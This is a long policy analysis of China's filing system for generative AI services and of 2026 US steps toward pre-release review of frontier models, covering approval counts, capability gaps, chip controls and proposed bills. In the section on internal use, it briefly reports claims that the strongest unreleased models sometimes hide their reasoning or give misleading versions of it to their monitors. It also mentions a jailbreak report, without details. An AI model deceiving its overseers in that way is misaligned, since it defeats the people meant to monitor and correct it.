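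The procedure itself could produce very different waits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each review takes six weeks and a company needs four weeks to fix a problem. A model that passes both reviews on the first try waits 12 weeks. One that fails its first provincial review waits 22 weeks. One that passes in the province but fails nationally has to start again, and waits 28 weeks. A company can reduce the risk of a second round by testing carefully, but it cannot control how long officials take.

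The lack of a deadline also leaves room for a freeze. The Interim Measures don't prevent the CAC from suspending reviews without announcing an end date, as the game regulator did.

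## Has approval slowed Chinese AI?

Approval delayed the first Chinese chatbots by several months in 2023, but it has probably done little since then to slow the progress of Chinese models. Chinese laboratories moved closer to American ones while the filing rules were in force, and a shortage of computing power explains the remaining gap better than the rules do. The effect on small companies is harder to judge because the CAC lists only the services that passed.

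### How a release rule could slow progress

Companies don't need approval to train a model, so the filing rules can affect capabilities only indirectly. While a company waits, it earns nothing from the public and may struggle to raise money. It learns less about how people use its model, and its staff spend time on tests and documents instead of research. To get approval, it may also have to train the model on a narrower range of text.

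The damage from an approval delay depends on whether the company can start its next model while it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes six months to develop and three to approve. A company that keeps working launches every model three months late but still finishes one every six months. A company that needs the income or user data from each launch before starting the next model finishes one only every nine months, so it falls further behind with each model and after three years has made four instead of six.

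### Money, users and staff time

Investors are still funding Chinese AI. AI companies in Beijing raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That was more than 30% of the national total, so the national total was below about 317 billion yuan, or roughly $47 billion.

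American companies have much more money. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026). The two figures cover different periods and probably different kinds of funding. Approval may explain some of the difference, but the United States also restricts its own investors from funding Chinese AI companies, and a shortage of chips makes those companies a riskier investment.

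User data is not scarce either. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026). ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users by mid-2026. A company still waiting to launch gets none of this data, though it can learn from invited testers and foreign customers. The approval requirement may therefore help companies that are already approved stay ahead.

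Compliance requires little staff time, at minimum, for a large laboratory. People must check 5,000 training items and answers, which would take 250 hours, or about six weeks' work for one person, at an assumed three minutes each. Preparing documents, fixing failures and repeating the tests after important updates take more time. The work would be a much greater burden for a start-up with ten engineers than for Tencent.

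### What political filtering costs

Filing could also weaken a model by making its developer leave things out. The campaign group Human Rights in China (2026) reports that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run. That could affect a model more deeply than a list of blocked words would.

Outsiders have been able to test whether political restrictions weakened DeepSeek's R1, because anyone can download the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained R1 further so that it would discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that its version did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning, so the restrictions don't seem to have held R1 back on those tests. The experiment could not show whether training on a wider range of text from the start would have produced a better model.

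In tests published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words. The share was 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have caused the increase by accident. Ordinary coding tests would miss the problem because they rarely contain politically sensitive words.

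The Beijing company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If filtering out political material works similarly, it should mainly harm answers about history and politics and have little effect on the coding and scientific skills that most capability tests measure.

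### The wait before August 2023

The clearest delay came before the filing system existed. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could offer it only to invited users until it opened to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) puts the delay at roughly six months and attributes it to the security assessment that the new rules required.

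The dates suggest that uncertainty about the rules contributed to the delay. The CAC published its draft rules on 11 April, nearly four weeks after Baidu's presentation, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Ernie Bot opened 16 days later. For most of the wait, Baidu did not know what the final rules would require. Baidu may also have spent some of the time improving the chatbot, so the state was not necessarily responsible for the whole delay.

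This wait resembles a game freeze more than ordinary review, because companies with a finished product had no release date. It probably hurt Chinese developers less than a freeze hurt game studios. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Chinese companies were not losing their home market to it. Baidu also had income from its search business.

Later launches suggest that a company can avoid much of the delay by filing early. Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before its model became famous. Registering an algorithm is separate from filing a model, but the example shows that a company can do some of the paperwork long before a major launch. Most updates probably don't go back to the CAC, so the longest waits now probably fall on companies filing for the first time.

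### Has filing ever stopped?

The table shows how many services the CAC had cleared by each date. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui (2025) in China Daily. The 2025 totals come from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), China Daily, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

For 2026, the June and August figures come from two reports by the financial news outlet 第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC published the October total. The February and April totals are the total for 2025 plus the new filings in two notices from the policy database Digital Policy Alert.

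| Date | Services filed so far | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | about 16 |
| December 2024 | 302 | about 29 |
| March 2025 | 346 | about 15 |
| August 2025 | 538 | about 38 |
| December 2025 | 748 | about 53 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 24 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 36 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | about 67 |

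The CAC has cleared new services in every two-month period of 2026 so far. The dates for 2024 are further apart, so there could have been a pause of some months between them. Filings were slowest in the first months of 2025 and 2026, probably because of the New Year holidays. This looks very different from the game freezes, when no new licences were listed for most of a year.

Many small companies register. On the algorithm register, 76% of organisations have a single entry, according to Pi and colleagues. The five with the most entries (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) together have 105 of the 5,822. However, the filed services are concentrated geographically, with about 30% coming from Beijing at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

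### Why a count of approvals shows neither speed nor delay

The number of services cleared each month does not show how long each one waited. When a queue is roughly stable, the average wait follows from its length:

average wait = services in the queue ÷ services cleared per month

The CAC does not publish how many services are waiting for approval, so the average wait can't be calculated from the number of approvals alone. In September and October 2026 it cleared about 67 services a month. At that rate, the average wait would be a month and a half if 100 services were waiting and six months if 400 were.

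A rising count can also reflect stricter enforcement. App registrations rose from 46 in January and February 2026 to 224 in September and October. The CAC's campaign against missing paperwork began in April, so some of the apps registered later may already have been running. The counts also leave out products that companies dropped to avoid the process.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) uses a count of registrations to argue that strict central regulation slows innovation. It reports that China had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, about 70 of them large language models, while the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 500,000 open-source ones. The argument has some force, because when every public service needs clearance, some companies will give up on products they would have tried elsewhere, and a young industry experiments most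 in its earliest months.

But the two numbers measure different things. Anyone can upload a model to the Hugging Face library, including minor variants of existing ones, and Chinese laboratories publish there too. The 546 probably include entries from the algorithm register, because the CAC had cleared only 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 188 by the following August. Chun and colleagues also weaken their own case by saying that enforcement was relatively lax and that start-ups without a large public presence could escape attention.

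Stanford's AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, a much smaller gap than the Hugging Face comparison implies. Since only 30 Chinese models made the list, most of the 1,245 filed services are not models that matter to the global frontier.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capabilities. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time has come from the United States.

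The smallest gap between Chinese and American models was four months, which limits how much of the lag approval can explain. If filing had delayed every Chinese model by six months, Chinese laboratories would have had to be privately ahead of American ones for the gap to get that small. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, and publishing a model's weights probably requires no filing, so their release dates may include no approval delay.

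Percentage gaps between the top models vary more, because each source uses different tests. Abiri cites the figures in the table's first two rows from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the June 2026 figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the October figure comes from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The last row uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which 祁 (2026) compared in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* for the technology news site 钛媒体.

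| Date | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Chatbot Arena | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Chatbot Arena | 1.7% |
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | around 3% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis (65 points against 47) | 28% |

The rows do not form a single trend. In Bloomberg Intelligence's series, the gap narrowed from an average of 10–15% over the previous year to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. The jump to 28% comes largely from a change to Artificial Analysis' index, which added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 and ranked fourth on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the new version it scored 47 and ranked twelfth, the highest of any Chinese model.

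祁 considers the new tests fairer because they are closer to the long, complex work that people now want from AI. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this view. It compared open-weight and closed models on 17 tests and found that the open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

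The gap in late 2026 is smaller when measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months since January 2026. A three-month lag can still mean a large difference in scores when the best models are improving quickly.

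Alibaba's Qwen4-Max does not change this picture yet. Alibaba released the model in mid-November and said it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But Kimi was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, so Qwen4-Max either scored lower or had no score yet.

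China had binding rules on generative AI from August 2023, and the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in the following year and a half. Abiri uses this to argue that regulation is compatible with progress, and adds that most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks once companies knew which documents to submit. The FDA also became faster, with its median review time for new drugs falling from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that gave reviewers more money and fixed deadlines.

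China's record shows that requiring approval before release does not necessarily stop a country from catching up. It does not show that the rules were harmless, because Chinese models might have caught up faster without them. Abiri's evidence that models passed within weeks is thin, because the sources cited for it mostly count approvals, which does not show how long each took. One source reports that 11 companies had clearance by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, but some of them had been waiting since spring. Abiri also cites analysts in China who warned that the 2023 rules might slow domestic companies more than Western ones.

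### Do chips explain the gap better?

The best rival explanation is that Chinese laboratories have too little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that Anthropic had spent over ten times more on computing in the previous year than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A laboratory with fewer chips can't run as many experiments or train models as large. Unlike approval, a shortage of chips affects research directly, even if the company never releases a product.

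The shortage may be getting worse. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to get around chip import limits. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

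If Moonshot now releases a model about every six months, doubling the interval would give it three models in three years instead of six. That is fewer than the four released by the hypothetical company that stops for three months to wait for each approval.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) cites this crackdown alongside chip controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips, and reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. 祁 adds that American laboratories increasingly use their own models to speed up AI research, which could widen their lead. Neither writer emphasises approval as a cause.

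The chip shortage also cannot by itself explain why the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed and then perhaps widened again, because the shortage has lasted for years. Chinese laboratories were short of chips in 2024, when the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power, and the gap between the models still shrank. DeepSeek trained its best-known model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The newest chip rule came after Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it did not cause that model's low score. The spread of better testing and the crackdown on distillation fit the timing more closely.

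The main filing duty has stayed much the same since 2023, so if approval were making companies stop between models, the gap should have grown steadily. Instead, it has widened at some times and narrowed at others. In the second half of 2026, when Chinese models may have lost ground, the CAC was clearing more services than ever.

A better test would compare Chinese laboratories with foreign ones that have similar computing power and no approval rule, but few such laboratories exist. Amazon is a rough check. It has plenty of chips and needs no approval to release a model in the United States. Yet Raschka found its open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. A company's skill and priorities evidently also matter a great deal.

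### Has approval left fewer companies?

China has more strong AI developers than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. China also gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier (MLex, *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Like the counts of game companies, this number depends on how the register defines the industry, and most of these companies probably build on other companies' models.

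Users are more concentrated than developers. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in mid-2026, equal to 63% of the generative AI users counted in China six months earlier. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin, so it could promote Doubao to a huge audience without help from the filing rules. Approval may still add to the advantage of large companies, which can handle the wait and the paperwork more easily.

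### Why some AI companies moved abroad

Manus is the best-known AI company to leave China. It launched an agent of the same name in March 2025, moved its head office to Singapore a few months later and laid off most of its staff in China. The company said it was adjusting its teams for efficiency. Press reports linked the changes to funding and technology. The American investment firm Benchmark had led a funding round in Manus, and the US Treasury had asked about the deal because of US limits on investment in Chinese AI. The agent also relied on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

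Approval may have played some part in the company's decision to leave, since an app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use the lighter registration procedure. But it already knew how to get through the process. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Monica, the company's earlier assistant, had completed its registration in Beijing.

An AI company has more to gain from moving abroad than a game studio, which can already export without a licence. It may gain American investors, American models and easier access to advanced chips. Other companies have kept their staff in China and rented foreign data centres instead. If the new American rule stops this, more laboratories may have a reason to move their researchers too, whether or not the filing requirement changes.

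## What would approval before release do to frontier models elsewhere?

If other countries required approval before release, the public would probably get new frontier models later, but companies would go on developing them. A company can train and use a model while waiting for permission to sell it. The wait would hurt the company most if it didn't know how long the wait would last, or if its rivals didn't have to wait.

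### Which findings from games carry over

| | Online game in China | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | A finished script, images and rules | Behaviour that varies with each user's request |
| What the government fears | Addiction, gambling, unacceptable politics | Mainly cyberattacks in the United States, mainly political content in China |
| How long it sells | Years, if it succeeds | Often about a year before a better model replaces it |
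| Who can enforce a ban | App stores and phone makers | The developer and its cloud provider, but nobody once the weights are public |
| What a blocked company can do | Sell abroad, update old games, sell through Steam | Use the model internally, sell older models, publish the weights if the rule permits |

Reviewers can read a game's whole script and play it before the public does, so they know most of what it contains when they license it. A model is much harder to review. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that the engineers who build a large language model cannot anticipate or test for all its uses. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, whose models would have to pass any such review. Reviewers can only sample what a model does, so a month of review gives less certainty about a model than about a game.

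In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider drug approval as a possible template for regulating AI. They define approval regulation as government licensing based partly or wholly on evidence from required experiments. They conclude that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. Harm may also spread to people who never used the AI, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, and they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

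The harm done by unpredictable waits is the finding from games that should apply best to AI models, because it depends more on money and planning than on the kind of product. This assumes that AI companies commit money in advance, as they do when they rent computing power for months or years.

The finding that revenue survives a freeze is less likely to hold for AI. Chinese game revenue kept growing through the first freeze because players stayed with games that already had licences. AI companies could also keep selling older models, but only if their customers did not switch to a better product that the rule didn't cover. A business can often change models by editing a few lines of software, and it can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Steam gave Chinese players a much smaller way around the game licensing rules.

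The pressure on small game studios has no exact equivalent in AI, because few small companies train frontier models. The closest case is a start-up whose only product can't work without a model awaiting approval. It would have no part in the review and might have no other income during the wait.

Chinese studios could also sell abroad without a licence, and established ones put more work into foreign markets after 2018. American AI companies might not have that option. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models by barring foreigners from using them.

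### How much selling time a delay costs

A delay does more damage to a product with a short selling life. Suppose a company has a model ready for release, and a rival's better model will take its customers 12 months later. A two-month review would use up a sixth of the model's selling life, and a nine-month freeze would use up three quarters. A game that sells for five years would lose 15% of its selling life to the same freeze. The table gives the same calculation for other products.

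| Selling life without a delay | 30-day review | Two-month review | Nine-month freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 33% | all of it |
| 12 months | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| 24 months | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| 60 months | 2% | 3% | 15% |

These figures assume that the delay shortens the selling life, which is true only if the rival's model arrives on the same date whatever happens to the company's own. More generally:

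share of selling life lost = (own delay − delay to the rival's model) ÷ selling life

If the same two-month review applies to both companies, the rival's model also comes out two months late, and the company earns the same income, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, income that arrives two months late is worth about 1.6% less, and income that arrives nine months late is worth about 7% less. Users still wait two months longer for every model, but new models reach them as often as before.

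Even a freeze that applies to everyone can cost a company all the revenue a model would have earned from the public. Suppose a company has a model ready on the first day of a nine-month freeze and finishes a better one six months later. When the freeze ends, the company will release the better model, and the first may never earn anything from the public. A games company could still release both of its games, because a new game does not usually make the studio's previous one worthless.

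The calculation also spreads sales evenly over a model's life. A new model is probably worth most to its developer while nobody else can match it, and that period may be much shorter than a year. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. If a company had three months before a free substitute appeared, a two-month review that its rival did not face would use up two thirds of that time.

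On the other hand, a review doesn't delay a release if it runs alongside tests the company would have done anyway. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes several weeks of looking for weaknesses in the model's protections before launch. A regulator could complete part of its review during those weeks.

### Training and internal use

A rule on release does not cover the most capable models while their developers keep them inside the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell. According to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer think the companies can release these models safely, and some want future frontier models to stay in-house.

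These people are unnamed, but public events support part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Customers at the time did not have that version.

Requiring approval before release would slow capabilities only indirectly, as in China, because developers could keep using a blocked model for their own research.

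The second is that a release rule would miss some of the danger, because some of it arises before release. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face. Researchers also said that the strongest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

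Strict approval might encourage companies to keep models to themselves. Some people in the industry want the leading companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. If "release" meant only letting customers use a model directly, a company could sell the work of a model that no regulator had reviewed.

### What the United States does now

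The American system began as voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

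The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, so they don't limit how long the public waits. The window was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. If rivals don't wait, a model with a 12-month selling life would lose about 25% of its selling time with a 90-day wait, 8% with 30 days and 4% with 14.

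The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary approach would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

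Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred the company from giving any foreign national access. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone that evening. It probably did so because a company that sells over the internet cannot easily check each user's nationality.

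The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The interruption lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a 12-month selling life. Like a Chinese freeze, it had no announced end date, but it affected one company and came after release, so Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using.

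On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company presented the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

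### Is it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none would alone. It points out that OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and launched in full only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light". Companies find it hard to refuse a request from officials who have just shown what they can do to a company that displeases them.

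Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Their agreement strengthens the argument, but the argument rests on two cases in one month, and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, including its hope of shaping the permanent process.

The government reportedly finished the permanent framework in early August but has not published it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company may still share a model with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. In September the group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model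 release* (Allen, 2026).

The secrecy of the American review makes its effects hard to measure. China publishes the names of games and AI services that pass, so outsiders can see whether approvals have stopped. If the American review slowed down, the public might learn of it only if a company complained.

The legal basis for blocking a model is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. Using the law this way treats access to a model as access to outputs that do not exist yet, which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said does not count as releasing technology. The department could instead have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created such a category. A court might therefore have stopped the action against Anthropic if the company had challenged it and the government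 had not backed down first.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would give the US government an explicit power to block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, but none is law.

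| Proposal | Main requirement | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Closest to a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is behind the MONITOR Act. His essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compared AI with social media, where Congress had left companies to regulate themselves, and backed independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would bring American law closest to China's filing system, though with a different purpose. Chinese officials mainly test whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, while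 the American debate is mostly about what a model could help someone do, or do by itself.

The FRONTIER Act began as a lighter measure. The July 2026 version combined transparency rules, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its sponsors promised uniform standards instead of what a co-sponsor called a "fifty-state patchwork", as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. An emergency power can stop the few models that look dangerous without delaying the rest, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time.

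### The case for approval

Approval gives people time to find a danger before millions of users have the model. If the model can find flaws in common software, the government and the companies that run power grids or banks can also use that time to find and repair those flaws before attackers get the model. The June order follows this reasoning by giving trusted partners access before everyone else. OpenAI objected that a limited launch leaves out many defenders.

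Approval also changes what a company gains from testing. Suppose two rivals would each need two months to test a model thoroughly. If only one does so, it loses two months of selling time to its rival, so both have a reason to cut their tests short. If a rule makes both wait, careful testing no longer puts either behind. This assumes that the regulator can tell thorough tests from superficial ones and that the rule applies to every serious rival.

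Anthropic added safeguards and the government restored access within three weeks, which is some evidence that the threat of a ban works. But no outsider has shown how much safer the safeguards made the models, and a company under that much pressure might agree to measures that mainly reassure officials.

Support for slowing down also comes from inside the industry. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Approval before release would affect that pace only indirectly, because automated development happens before release.

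Abiri argues that regulation does less harm than its opponents claim. Technical leads disappear within months, Abiri says, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains little lasting advantage. Abiri also cites a review of research on environmental rules, which found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research covers industries such as manufacturing, where a few months matter less than in AI. Short leads support Abiri's argument about countries, but they also make a delay of a given length a larger share of a company's lead.

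### The case against approval

Opponents worry most about the discretion that approval would give officials. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that later administrations will use even a well-meant power over releases as a political tool. It would rather build on voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024.

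The Anthropic case shows why the worry is reasonable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the shutdown arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon of a "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore its safety rules, and it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its work for the Defense Department, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. This is hypothetical, but it would be hard to detect because the framework is unpublished.

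Approval could also entrench the largest companies. Rogers found that inexperienced firms gained most when the FDA eased its rules for medical devices. Requiring approval for AI models might likewise favor experienced companies if experience with reviewers helps them pass, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have years of it. Early access for trusted partners could entrench some customers too, since a bank on the list gets a new model weeks before competitors that aren't on it.

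The third objection is that developers or customers will go elsewhere. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win foreign customers. A two-month review of every American model would use up less than a third of the average seven-month American lead, and a nine-month freeze would more than erase it. This comparison covers only models that customers can buy, and American companies would keep their internal lead. It also assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

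If the rule covered every model offered in the United States, developers would gain little by moving, as with Chinese game licences. If it covered only models developed there, they would have a reason to leave, although their chips, staff and investors would still tie them to the country.

### Deadlines and the capacity to meet them

A deadline protects a company only if something happens when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI did not finish in time, and CAISI could never block a release. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

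Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit three models a month and the agency can test two. With no deadline, 12 models are waiting after a year, and a newly submitted one waits six months. If developers may release a model after one month without an answer, nobody has to wait longer than that, but a third of the models reach the public without a finished review. Enough additional testers would prevent both the long waits and the unfinished reviews.

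China's 2016 deadlines for simple games did not prevent long waits, while the FDA became much faster at reviewing drugs when it received both deadlines and more money. The June order sets no time limits for the government's responses, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the Congressional Research Service found no new funding in it.

Hadfield and Clark propose another way to add capacity. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and competition would reward regulators with better testing tools. Companies might look for the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to audit every regulator. If the regulators were independent of AI companies, the approach would avoid one weakness of China's micro-drama system, in which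 a video platform may review a possible competitor.

### Published criteria and updates

There is better evidence that published criteria speed up reviews than that deadlines do. FDA guidance, for example, seems to have shortened reviews of heart devices by about 40%. The American framework for AI lacks such criteria. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer has little chance to challenge a decision that its model is "covered", because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

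Some secrecy is justified, because a public list of hacking tests would let developers train models to do well on them and might give attackers ideas. But the government could publish the abilities it tests for and the evidence it accepts while keeping the questions secret, much as China does with its filing tests. Published standards may also be legally necessary in the United States. If courts decide that a model's output is protected speech, a licensing law would probably need clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

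The criteria must also specify which models need review. Many rules have decided this by the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that such thresholds are becoming less useful because companies increasingly improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training.

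Those later changes could matter more than the first review. If a company updates a model every three months and each update needs a 30-day review, the review takes up about a third of the time between updates. If updates need no review, a company could get a modest model approved and make it dangerous afterwards. China's system is closer to leaving updates unreviewed. As a compromise, officials could review only updates that measurably increase a model's dangerous abilities, but they would have to say how they measure the increase.

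### Smaller firms and open weights

Chinese game licensing hurt small companies partly because the same procedure applied to a ten-person studio and to Tencent. Frontier AI rules can avoid this with a size threshold. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, covered developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would also exempt a new laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing, however capable its model.

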